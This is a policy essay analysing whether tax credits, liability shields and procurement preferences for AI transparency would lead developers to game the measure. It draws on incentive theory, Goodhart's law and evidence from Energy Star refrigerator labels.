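# Would subsidies for measurable AI transparency lead developers to game the measure?

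## What a subsidy for AI transparency would pay for

AI transparency is the extent to which people outside a company can find out what its AI systems do, how they work and how the company builds and tests them. Governments can order developers to be more transparent, as several American states now do. They can also reward transparency with tax credits, grants, preference in government purchasing or protection from lawsuits, and advocacy groups, law professors and legislators have drafted such schemes since 2025. Any reward has to depend on a *measure*, something an official can observe, such as dollars spent, documents published or a test score. A developer may be able to raise the measure in ways that add little or nothing to anyone's understanding. This is *gaming*, whether or not it breaks a rule.

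Subsidies for AI transparency would almost certainly lead developers to game the measure to some extent, because every measure in the current proposals can go up while outsiders learn nothing new. How much public money this would waste depends mostly on the subsidy's design, above all on whether someone independent checks the result in a way the developer cannot prepare for.

The word "transparency" covers two things. *Disclosure* is information a developer publishes or hands over about its data, computing power, tests, policies and incidents. A typical example is the model card, a public document that describes what went into a model, how the developer tested it and where it tends to fail. *Interpretability* is the study of what goes on inside a model and why it produces the outputs it does. The field exists because nobody writes a modern AI system line by line. Training adjusts an enormous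 number of numerical settings until the outputs are good, and the result is a black box even to the people who made it. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists, starts from this problem. A developer could publish every test result for a model its own staff don't understand, or understand a model quite well and tell nobody.

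Both are worth paying for only if they give the public *real insight*, meaning understanding that lets an outsider predict, check or correct what a model or its developer does. If a hospital reads a forty-page model card and still cannot tell when the system will misread a scan, it has received disclosure but no real insight.

### Why developers supply too little

The economic case for a subsidy is that one company bears the cost of transparency while much of the benefit goes to others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem for safety, which is closely related to transparency. In the model, one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider first decides how much to invest in making the model safer, then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. The firms then make their own safety investments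 and decide how much to sell. The provider earns a return on safety only through the fee, and it has already spent the money when bargaining starts, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. As an invented example, suppose an improvement costs the provider $6 million and is worth $10 million to its customers. If bargaining splits that value evenly, the provider gets back only $5 million, so it doesn't make the improvement.

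Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, not catastrophes, and it contains no variable for transparency. Developers probably capture even less of the benefit from transparency, because they can charge for access to a safer model, but anyone can use a published method for free. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that a lab that publishes an interpretability breakthrough cannot stop its competitors from adopting it.

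Disclosure carries two further risks for a developer. Some of the most informative material, such as the instructions a developer gives to the people who rate its model's answers, is also know-how that a rival could copy. And a list of known failures helps customers, but it is just as helpful to a customer who sues over one of those failures. Several of the bills below make sense only as an attempt to remove this legal risk.

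The evidence that developers underinvest in practice is weaker than the theory. Much of it concerns OpenAI, which announced in 2023 that it would give 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on severe risks, then disbanded the team within a year. Arbel estimates that the team actually got 1 to 2 percent. But the Federation of American Scientists lists several recent interpretability results from the companies that build the most advanced systems, all produced without a dedicated tax credit. Developers have their own reasons to understand their products, so part of any subsidy would pay for work they would have done anyway.

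### Paying for spending

The most concrete proposal rewards money spent. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *AI Security Tax Incentive*, proposed in March 2025 that American developers receive a 25 percent tax credit for research in eight fields: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values), transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. Interpretability falls under transparency. To claim the credit a developer must

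- spend more on such research than it did the year before;
- publish the findings, with redactions where security calls for them;
- maintain a public responsible scaling policy, which sets out how the developer assesses and handles the risks of its models.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, and it would lapse after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explainer, gives the example of a fictional developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion in pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Matrix claims 25 percent of that spending, or $10 million, on its tax return.

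In this example, Haykel describes the $10 million as income that becomes exempt from tax, whereas a tax credit normally comes straight off the tax bill. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, the exemption saves Matrix $2.1 million, or about five cents for each dollar of research, rather than the twenty-five cents the headline rate suggests. A 25 percent subsidy might well persuade a research director to move a team when a 5 percent one would not.

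Haykel also applies the rate to all $40 million, not just to the increase. A developer that spends even one dollar more than the previous year's level, the *baseline*, therefore gets the credit on all its spending, while one that spends less gets nothing. Suppose Matrix spent $39 million last year and its research budget has since slipped to $38.5 million. If its accountants can find $600,000 of ordinary engineering that might pass as safety work, reported spending rises to $39.1 million and a true 25 percent credit pays almost $9.8 million. A credit on the increase alone would pay $25,000 for the same manoeuvre. The group's memo gives the rate and the baseline condition but doesn't specify whether the credit covers all spending or only the increase, so a statute could still fix this problem.

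The eight fields are also broad. "Security" includes protection against unauthorized access, which any company with valuable software pays for anyway. The published terms set no minimum for each field, so a developer could collect the whole credit without spending anything on interpretability.

The group hoped to get its credit into the 2025 budget reconciliation package. Axios reported at the time that Republicans had almost no interest in new rules for the industry and would probably accept incentives more readily. Faivre and Cen (2026) explain in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that tax measures in a reconciliation bill need only a simple majority, while a Senate filibuster can block most other bills. The credit is still a proposal. A selective tracker of federal AI bills from the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated in August 2026, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which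 deals with intimate images published without consent.

Eyal and Arbel, two law professors at the University of Alabama, make the fuller scholarly case. *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (2025) proposed combining a credit for safety research, a credit for customers who buy safe AI, rising tax penalties for developers who fall short, and the use of the penalty money for public research. The 2026 version, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety*, has three mechanisms, the last of which takes back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety work. Their precedent is the American tax credit for drugs that treat rare diseases. Arbel notes that pharmaceutical companies already had enough money before that credit, and that it changed where they spent the next dollar.

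The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, reports that Arbel and his co-author would begin with broad but verifiable categories of spending, including interpretability, and refine them as the field matures, because waiting for perfect metrics only favours work on more powerful systems. He reports that they also concede that without accepted metrics it is hard to tell genuine effort from superficial effort. Arbel is more confident in his later reply to the gaming objection. He argues that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially at a risk to their reputation. He and his co-author also provide for attestation and audits.

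This reply seems to address the wrong worry. *Relabelling*, which means reporting ordinary spending under the subsidized heading, needs no elaborate scheme and diverts no money. The company reports a salary it was already paying under that heading and keeps the credit. Even an honest accountant can't always tell which spending qualifies, since training a model to follow instructions faithfully is both alignment research and product development. Faivre and Cen run into the same difficulty when they consider taxing the electricity that AI uses, because utilities meter electricity but separating out AI's share is much harder.

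Even an honest report of spending doesn't show what the research achieved. Forty million dollars of interpretability research may explain a great deal about a model, or nothing. The publication condition is meant to address this, but Haykel leaves the implementing authorities to decide what counts as an acceptable publication, and most of the difficulty is in setting that standard. The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* sketches a simpler variant, in which a company could deduct 150% of a safety researcher's salary, but concludes that the idea has more problems than likely benefits.

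### Paying for items disclosed

A second group of schemes rewards developers for producing documents. The reward is usually protection from lawsuits. This costs the treasury nothing, but it is still a subsidy, because people harmed by a product lose a claim they would otherwise have had.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced such a bill in the U.S. Congress in June 2025, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It covers AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve clients. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors in that setting, except in cases of recklessness or willful misconduct, if it published a model card and a "model specification" and gave professionals clear documentation of the product's limits. The specification, the more revealing document, includes the standing instructions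 given to a model before the user types anything, any guiding charter the developer used in training, and the guidance it gave to human raters. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for each redaction. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new material failure. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows the bill still in committee.

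These terms are strict for the genre, but the definition of a model card has a weakness. The card must be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so if every developer publishes thin cards, a developer can get full immunity with a thin card.

A 2026 Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has looser terms than the RISE Act and covers far larger harms. It would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. These are at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, through specified routes such as a biological weapon. In return, the developer would publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report. The protocol need contain only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and the developer could redact trade secrets and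 proprietary information without the RISE Act's limits. OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic supported a rival one. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bar was very low and that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

Illinois then enacted a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A subsidy for documents the law already requires would buy nothing, so it has to pay for something beyond the legal minimum.

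South Korea has a reward of this type in force. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, and Article 35 covers "high-impact" AI. The law firm Shin & Kim writes that when government bodies buy products that use such AI, they must give priority to those that have been assessed for their effect on fundamental rights. Businesses need only "make efforts" to carry out the assessment, Chambers and Partners notes, so much of their motive comes from the purchasing priority. In both summaries, the priority goes to products that have been assessed, and neither mentions what the assessment must find.

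Counting items doesn't measure their content. An official can confirm in a minute that a report exists and has a heading for each required topic, but needs expertise and access to the model to find out whether the paragraphs under those headings are true, complete and useful. A developer could therefore practice *surface compliance*, meeting the wording of a requirement while withholding what it was meant to reveal. For example, a protocol that promises "rigorous testing against industry benchmarks" without naming the tests or the results might well satisfy a demand for a high-level summary.

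### Paying for a measured property of the model

The remaining option is to test the model and base the subsidy on the result. This comes closest to paying for transparency itself, but it is the option least ready for use.

In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, especially for military and other high-stakes uses. When comparing prices, an agency could add a charge to any system whose workings nobody can explain, to account for the vulnerabilities it may hide. The Federation also suggests grants, prizes, tax credits for developers and for companies that adopt interpretable systems, and advance government commitments to buy. But to prefer the more interpretable system, an agency has to rank systems by interpretability, and the Federation calls defining such a ranking "currently challenging" and standardized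 metrics potentially premature. Asking developers to disclose how they use interpretability before a release might not provide enough information for a ranking either.

Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit" that would give businesses using a certified model a tax credit of, say, 10 percent of what they spend on tokens, the units of text that providers bill for. A company with a $1 million bill would save $100,000, and developers would compete to have their models certified. The criteria would include resistance to hostile inputs and "interpretability of core reasoning". Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and revise them once or twice a year. A separate charter would give leading developers priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data. He bases his approach on tax advantages for energy-efficient appliances.

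A score covers only what the test examines. A certificate based on a model's reasoning on a thousand sample questions does not cover the developer's security or incident handling, and it may be weak evidence of how the model reasons on other questions. A score can also measure the wrong thing. Arbel himself cites findings that safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. If so, a developer could earn a better safety score just by building a stronger model.

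Someone also has to do the testing, and legislators have moved toward outside testing since 2025. California's legislature voted in 2026 to authorize independent bodies to examine developers' safety claims and sent the bill to the governor, as Telecompaper reported in *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. In Congress, the three serious bills on advanced AI would now impose mandatory requirements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three is law. If one passed, a subsidy could draw on test results that the developer did not write, which no proposal from 2025 could assume.

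### Four grades of gaming

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. For example, when nobody pays for model cards, a long and detailed card is decent evidence of a careful developer, since only a developer who ran many tests has much to report. Once length and detail earn money, careless developers write long cards too, and readers can no longer tell careful developers from careless ones, even if every card is accurate. Goodhart's law doesn't specify whether a measure loses a tenth of its value or nearly all of it, and a government would want to know that before spending anything.

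It helps to separate four grades of gaming, in rising order of dishonesty, because they call for different defences:

1. *Effort moved to what is measured.* The developer does real work, but takes it away from something useful that earns nothing. Example: engineers who used to investigate incidents now fill in extra sections of the model card.
2. *Relabelling.* The developer changes what it calls its spending and leaves the work as it was. Example: a company books routine debugging of its chatbot as interpretability research.
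3. *Behaviour tuned to the test.* The developer improves the result under test conditions and not elsewhere. Example: a developer trains its model to give tidy, checkable reasoning on the certifier's published questions, and on no others.
4. *False reporting.* The developer states something untrue. Example: a transparency report gives results for a safety test that nobody ran.

Only false reporting is plainly fraud. Relabelling gets closer to fraud as the claims get less plausible, and tuning to a test may break no rule unless the certifier has written one. Shifting effort to what is measured is the hardest to deal with, because an auditor who checks every line of the claim will find no errors. It is also hard to see from outside, since nobody had listed the work that stopped.

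The grade of gaming to expect depends largely on the form of payment. A credit for spending encourages developers to relabel other spending as transparency work. A reward for documents encourages them to shift effort into producing documents, and a reward for a score encourages them to tune to the test. Developers can also report falsely under any of these schemes, and are more tempted to do so as payments get larger and checks get rarer.

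## What economic theory predicts when a proxy is paid for

Employers have long faced this problem, because they can usually measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when pay depends on that part. Its running example is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. Supporters of such pay expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect whatever isn't on the test, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

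Either side can be right in the model, depending on whether an hour the teacher spends on one task makes an hour on the other more burdensome. The engineers in the earlier example, who stopped investigating incidents to fill in model cards, had two tasks that competed for their time. But if work on the card also gives the incident team its best leads, investigating becomes easier and the payment increases both.

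Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the employer can measure the first task without error, the best reward for an hour on it equals the value of that hour minus the value of the other work it displaces. As an invented example, suppose an hour on model cards is worth $300 to the public and an hour on incidents is worth $500. If each extra hour on cards displaces 12 minutes of incident work, the best reward is $300 − $100 = $200. If it displaces 48 minutes, the result is $300 − $400 = −$100, so the government shouldn't reward model cards at all. If each extra hour on cards instead leads to 12 *more* minutes of incident work, the best reward is $300 + $100 = $400, which is more than the hour on cards is worth by itself. Measurement error makes the best reward smaller when the agent dislikes risk.

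They also prove a starker result, using the example of a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. They assume that the contractor can shift effort freely between the two and will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to the measure, the best one then has no bonus, because any bonus for finishing on time, however small, would lead the contractor to stop paying attention to detail. The result depends on the assumption about the flat fee, which seems reasonable for AI developers, since they already publish some interpretability research without a dedicated tax credit.

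Pay in the fast-food industry fits the model. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by arguing that strong short-term incentives would lead a salaried manager to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant someone else owns. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show effort moving from one task to another. A later field experiment on home weatherization could test that more directly.

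### A worked example

A developer may also be able to raise its transparency score with work that has no value to anyone, whereas a teacher who drills basic skills is at least teaching basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their model can cover this case, giving manipulated accounting figures as an example, and add in a footnote that the best incentive balances the wasted work against the genuine work. A small example with invented numbers shows how to strike that balance.

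Let *g* be the real insight a developer produces and *a* its cosmetic effort, such as padding documents or rehearsing for the test. The official measure can't tell them apart, so the score is *g* + *a*. The state pays *b* for each point. Real insight costs the developer 2*g*² and cosmetic effort costs *a*²/2, all in millions of dollars. The squares mean that each further unit costs more than the one before, and at any given level another unit of real insight costs four times as much as another unit of cosmetic effort. The developer then chooses *g* and *a* to maximize its profit:

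profit = *b*(*g* + *a*) − 2*g*² − *a*²/2

The developer adds real insight until the next unit costs as much as it earns. That unit earns *b* and costs 4*g*, so *g* = *b*/4. The next unit of cosmetic effort also earns *b* but costs only *a*, so *a* = *b*. The score is therefore *b*/4 + *b* = 5*b*/4, and one fifth of it comes from real insight, whatever the rate of payment.

At a rate of 4, the developer produces one unit of insight and four of cosmetic effort, and the state pays 4 × 5 = 20. The developer spends 2 on insight and 8 on cosmetic effort, and keeps the remaining 10. At a rate of 8, it produces two units of insight and eight of cosmetic effort, and the state pays 8 × 10 = 80. The second unit of insight therefore costs the state 60, three times as much as the first.

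Whether the subsidy is worthwhile depends on the value of insight. Suppose each unit is worth 40 to the public. At a rate of 8, the public gets insight worth 80, and the developer uses up 40 in effort, 32 of it on cosmetic work. The net gain of 40 is the largest any rate can produce. The best rate is a fifth of the value of a unit of insight because only a fifth of each point reflects real insight. A finance ministry that counts the payment as a loss would choose a rate of 4, which buys insight worth 40 for 20. At a rate of 8, it would only break even. Gaming makes the subsidy much more expensive in this example, but a modest subsidy is still worthwhile.

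### When real and cosmetic work compete

The answer gets worse if the two kinds of effort compete. A lab may have only a few people who understand its models well enough to do either the research or a convincing imitation of it. To represent this, add a cost of 1.5*ga*, so that more of one kind of effort makes the other more expensive. Also suppose that the developer has its own reasons to understand its models and values each unit of insight at 4. Its profit is now:

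profit = *b*(*g* + *a*) + 4*g* − 2*g*² − *a*²/2 − 1.5*ga*

With no subsidy, the developer does no cosmetic work and adds insight until the next bit costs 4, at *g* = 1. A small subsidy of *b* per bit leads it to add more insight, so *g* = 1 + *b*/4. Cosmetic work is still unprofitable, because its first bit costs 1.5*g* and earns only *b*. The cost and the subsidy become equal at *b* = 2.4, where *g* = 1.6.

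Above that rate the developer does both kinds of work, and two conditions must hold together:

- for real insight, *b* + 4 = 4*g* + 1.5*a*
- for cosmetic effort, *b* = *a* + 1.5*g*

Solving them gives *g* = (16 − 2*b*)/7 and *a* = (10*b* − 24)/7. Real insight now falls as the state pays more. Raising the rate by 1 adds about 1.4 units of cosmetic effort. That effort raises the cost of the next unit of insight by about 2.1, which is more than the extra payment for it.

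| Payment per point | Real insight | Cosmetic effort | Score | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.84 |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 4.0 | 18 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8.0 | 64 |

At a rate of 4.5, the state pays 18 and gets only as much insight as it would have had without paying. At a rate of 8, it pays 64 and gets no insight. An official who sees only the score would think the programme was going very well, because the score rises from 1 to 8 and never drops.

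This result depends on the strength of the competition. If the added cost is 0.5*ga* instead of 1.5*ga*, real insight rises with every increase in the rate. The turning point in this example is a coefficient of 1, and the theory gives no reason to expect a real developer to be on one side of it rather than the other.

### Four ways a score can fail

In both examples a developer games the score on purpose, but a score can also lose its value when everyone is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways a score can lose its value, and only one requires someone whose aims differ from the regulator's.

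The simplest is the *regressional* effect. Any imperfect score is partly real insight and partly noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. Suppose insight and noise are independent, follow bell curves and contribute equally to the spread of transparency scores. A developer that scores 20 points above average will then, on average, have insight only 10 points above average. Nobody can remove this effect entirely, because no score is exact, but it is predictable, so an agency can allow for it.

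The *extremal* effect appears when scores move outside the range in which anyone has checked them. Among model cards of five to forty pages, longer ones may well be more informative. That pattern may not hold for a 900-page card, in which readers could miss the one important failure. The relationship may only ever have been a rough approximation, or something may change at high values, such as readers giving up.

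A *causal* effect arises when the regulator acts on a score that accompanies insight but does not cause it. Suppose developers that publish incident reports tend to understand their systems better because a strong safety team produces both the reports and the understanding. A subsidy for reports would then lead to more reports without creating strong safety teams. In a classroom example from *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she makes the number of questions part of the grade. Students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

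The *adversarial* effect is the one that matches gaming as defined here. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An AI developer paid for each flaw it disclosed could similarly release careless early versions full of easily found flaws. Its disclosures would all be true, but the public would face more flaws than before.

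How much damage this does depends partly on how large the errors in the score can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves this for the case where the error is unrelated to the goal. If errors follow a normal curve, so that very large ones almost never happen, pushing for high scores does only slight harm. If errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous ones occasionally occur, and that tail is heavier than the goal's, the top scores can be negatively related to the goal. The highest scorers are then mostly those with the largest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are unrelated and finds the same type of effect when neither has a heavy tail.

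This distinction is useful for choosing a measure. A checklist with a maximum of 100 points can't contain an error of 10,000 points, while a count of disclosed items or a total of claimed spending has no such ceiling. But if most developers reach the ceiling, the score no longer distinguishes between them.

### How much weight to give a score that developers can manipulate

Developers change their behaviour once they see the payment rule, so a subsidy based on how well the score predicted real insight beforehand may rely on a relationship that no longer holds. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what a decision-maker should do about this. In its model, people or firms differ both in what the decision-maker wants to know, here real insight, and in gaming ability, which is how far they will push up their score for a given reward. The observed score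 is real insight plus an inflation that grows with both gaming ability and the weight the decision-maker puts on the score.

Scores become hard to interpret when developers differ in their ability to game them. In the first worked example, all developers had the same costs, so an agency that knew those costs could divide every score by five and recover the real insight exactly, although gaming still wasted money. If some developers are much better at gaming than others, a high score could mean either a lot of insight or a lot of skill at inflating scores, and no simple correction separates the two.

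Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which insight and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. A naive agency looks at data from before the scheme, finds that each point of score predicts one point of insight, and uses a weight of 1. Developers then inflate their scores. If the agency keeps re-estimating and adjusting, it settles at a weight of about 0.68, which equals the amount of insight that each point of score predicts in the new data. The best weight is lower, about 0.59. By their formula, if ignoring the score gives an average squared error of 1, the naive weight does no better, the weight of 0.68 cuts the error to about 0.32, and the weight of 0.59 cuts it to about 0.29. So in this case most of the benefit comes from adjusting for developers' reaction, and lowering the weight further adds a little more.

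Lowering the weight slightly below 0.68 helps. Because 0.68 already makes the best use of the available data, a small change reduces accuracy very little, while the weaker incentive reduces gaming and makes the data more informative. In this case, the loss of accuracy from further reductions outweighs these benefits once the weight falls below 0.59.

An agency may find this rule hard to keep. Once developers have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores are more trustworthy, and an analyst using the new data would recommend 0.74. If the agency follows that advice, the gaming returns. The rule works only if the agency can commit to using the score less than its accuracy seems to justify. Frankel and Kartik also find that the right weight generally falls as the stakes or the ease of manipulation rise, provided better firms aren't worse at gaming. They suggest moving weight toward whatever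 is harder to manipulate. For example, a credit score should rely more on the length of a person's credit history and less on how much credit they are using this month. For a transparency subsidy, that would mean more weight on a test the developer can't rehearse and less on the length of its documents.

There are two exceptions. If careless developers are also the most inclined to game the measure, their inflated scores narrow the gap with better developers. Each remaining point of difference may then represent more than one point of insight, and the best weight can exceed 1 when gaming is mild. An agency may also want a higher weight if it aims to encourage effort as well as judge who has made it. The second exception matters a good deal for a subsidy, whose purpose is usually to get developers to do more.

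Many schemes approve or reject instead of paying by the point, as with a certificate that makes customers eligible for a tax credit. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test of this type when a firm can secretly falsify its inputs, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Their leading example is a carmaker facing an emissions test. The best test has a pass mark above the standard the regulator cares about.

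In another invented example, a developer deserves a certificate if its true score is at least 50 out of 100. The certificate is worth $10 million and faking costs $400,000 per point, so a developer can afford to fake at most 25 points. If the pass mark is 50, every developer with a true score above 25 can pass. If the pass mark is 75, a developer at 49 would have to spend $10.4 million to win $10 million, so it doesn't try. A developer at 60 spends $6 million to fake a score of 75 and passes. Some falsification still happens, but only by firms that deserve the certificate. A reported score of 60 gets no credit, although it would prove compliance if everyone told the truth.

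Even this stops working perfectly when faking gets cheaper. At $150,000 per point, a developer just below 50 can reach a pass mark of 100 for about $7.5 million. If true scores are spread evenly over the scale, the best test sets the pass mark at 100 and gives that developer about a 25 percent chance of approval if it reports honestly, just enough to make faking not worth the money. If faking is cheaper still, some deserving developers must also fail. If faking costs nothing, the test is useless unless it can also detect tampering.

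### Which requirements a regulator can enforce

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study when a regulator who sees only a model's outputs can keep out every provider that breaks the rules and still admit every provider that follows them. In their framework, a provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence's earnings depend on the model's performance on test data, up to a fixed maximum. Under a good menu, a provider expects to lose by paying the fee if it knows its model is non-compliant, and to profit if it knows its model complies.

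They prove that such a menu exists if and only if the set of non-compliant results is a *credal set*, meaning it is closed and convex. Closedness is a technical condition about results exactly on the boundary. Convexity is the condition with practical consequences, since it requires any random mixture of failing models to count as failing too.

Ordinary checklists easily break this condition. Suppose a certificate requires a model's explanations to be correct more than half the time on medical questions and more than half the time on financial ones. One model scores 90 percent on medicine and 30 percent on finance, and another scores 30 percent on medicine and 90 percent on finance. Both fail. But a provider that sends each question to one of the two at random, with equal probability, scores 60 percent on each subject and passes without improving either model. Each requirement is enforceable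 alone, and the problem appears only when the regulator combines them.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the loophole in a simulation with three forbidden patterns of results. A provider that mixed all three equally got a licence from a regulator that tested against each pattern separately, but not from one that also forbade the mixtures. In a second experiment, they tested two image classifiers that had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by relying on the background. The regulator forbade mixtures of background-reliant and random guessing. The classifier that relied less on backgrounds eventually earned the maximum payout of 250 on an entry fee of 15, and the other never earned back its fee.

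If a provider can pass a regulator's checklist by mixing models that each fail it, the regulator can fix this in two ways, each with a drawback. It can forbid every mixture of failing models, but this also excludes honest providers whose results happen to look like a mixture. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average of the scores. A mixture can never score higher on an average than its best component, so providers gain nothing by mixing, but they can then make up for poor explanations in finance with excellent ones in medicine.

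The theorem is about perfect enforcement, so a requirement that fails the condition may still keep out most bad providers. It also assumes that providers are rational and know how good their own models are. A more important limit for transparency is that the regulator sees only outputs. The framework therefore applies fairly directly to a subsidy that depends on test results, but much less to one for documents or spending. A government that wanted to pay developers for understanding how their models work internally would need access that the framework rules out.

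### The cost of gaming relative to real work

The one-fifth share in the first worked example comes entirely from the assumption that real insight costs four times as much as cosmetic effort. If the two cost the same, half the score would be real. If cosmetic effort cost a quarter of what the example assumes, the real share would fall to one seventeenth. Audits and penalties would raise the real share by making cosmetic effort more expensive. The best weight in Frankel and Kartik's model and the best pass mark in Perez-Richet and Skreta's also depend on the cost of manipulation, which is an input to all of these models.

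Text-based measures are probably becoming easier to game. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model contests in which one score combines creative effort, which depends on a person's expertise, with mechanical effort, which AI makes more productive. When AI is weak, better contestants score higher. As AI improves, the weaker contestants become indistinguishable from one another, while the stronger ones still stand out. Above some level of AI capability, everyone relies on mechanical effort and the scores no longer distinguish better contestants from worse ones. AI developers have unusually good access to AI tools and can now write a long, fluent transparency report with very little effort.

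Their evidence shows only that scores were informative when AI was weak. They used a language model to classify the techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from competitions on Kaggle, a data science website. Stronger contestants used roughly 50 percent more creative techniques than weaker ones and about the same number of mechanical ones, and their scores were about 4 percent higher. These competitions took place before ChatGPT appeared, so the collapse at high capability remains a theoretical prediction.

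Qiu and colleagues also recommend steeper rewards for top performers, whereas Frankel and Kartik recommend making rewards less sensitive to the score. Their advice differs because their goals differ. Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker wants only to judge firms accurately, while Qiu and colleagues' contest organizer wants more creative work, which a larger top prize can encourage as long as creative work still affects who wins. A transparency subsidy is meant to do both, so how steep its rewards should be depends on whether additional real work still affects the score or cosmetic work has become so easy that it decides the ranking.

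The cost of faking a result, relative to the cost of earning it, almost certainly differs between forms of payment. Moving an engineer's salary to another line of the accounts costs close to nothing, while faking a good result on an unseen test may cost nearly as much as earning one. These guesses only rank the forms of payment, though, and the right size for a subsidy depends on the actual ratios. The best available evidence on those ratios comes from industries where firms have already stood to gain or lose money based on a number they could influence.

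## How manufacturers responded to energy labels

Household appliance manufacturing is one such industry. In 1992 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced Energy Star, a voluntary label for products that use less energy than comparable ones. Federal law caps the electricity a new refrigerator may use in a year, and a model must use at least a set percentage less than that cap to earn the label. If the cap is 600 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and the label requires 20 percent less, a model that uses 480 kWh gets the same label as one that uses 300 kWh.

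The rewards closely resemble those in the AI proposals. Federal agencies generally have to buy labelled or similarly efficient products, and American consumers have received tax credits and rebates for buying them. For most of the programme's history, manufacturers certified their products by using their own figures to send the EPA a list of those that met the standard. Houde explains in *Bunching with the Stars* (2022) that this cost almost nothing because other rules already required manufacturers to measure energy use.

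### Where refrigerators landed

Houde compared the energy use that manufacturers reported for full-size refrigerators on the U.S. market from 2003 to 2011 with each model's legal cap. Most models either just met the cap or exactly met the label's threshold. Economists call this clustering *bunching*. Each manufacturer tended to sell both labelled and unlabelled models, so the bunching didn't come from a split between green companies and low-cost ones.

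The EPA tightened the label's requirement from 10 to 15 percent below the legal cap in January 2004, and to 20 percent in April 2008. Both times, the cluster of models just meeting the requirement moved with it. The agency usually gives exactly one year's notice, and manufacturers introduced models that met the new requirement in the year of the announcement, then discontinued the old ones after the change took effect. Over the years, the group of models at the legal cap shrank while the group at the label's requirement grew.

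The reward for qualifying for the label was fairly small. When the requirement became stricter in 2008, 1,193 of the 2,752 refrigerator models at one large retailer lost the label, although the machines hadn't changed. Houde compared their prices with those of models whose status had stayed the same. This comparison is a little unreliable because a recession was starting, but two others support it. In 2010, 21 models lost the label without warning after a dispute about testing, and their prices fell. Houde also found 50 pairs of models that looked identical to a buyer and differed only in electricity use and the label. Overall, he estimates that the label added 1 to 6 percent to the price, or $13 to $78 on a $1,300 refrigerator.

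Houde argues that manufacturers and shops captured most or all of the value of the electricity savings, but his figures for the matched pairs don't support this. He values the savings at about $100 over the life of a refrigerator that costs about $1,000, which is 10 percent of the price, not the 1 percent he gives. The extra markup was only 1 to 3 percent.

Refrigerator makers redesigned much of their range for a premium of a few percent plus access to rebates and federal buyers. This is evidence against Arbel's reply to the gaming objection, which was that developers would not go to great lengths for a modest subsidy. Designing a product to meet a label's threshold isn't gaming in itself, though, because a refrigerator that uses 20 percent less electricity is a real improvement.

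### What the line did to effort above it

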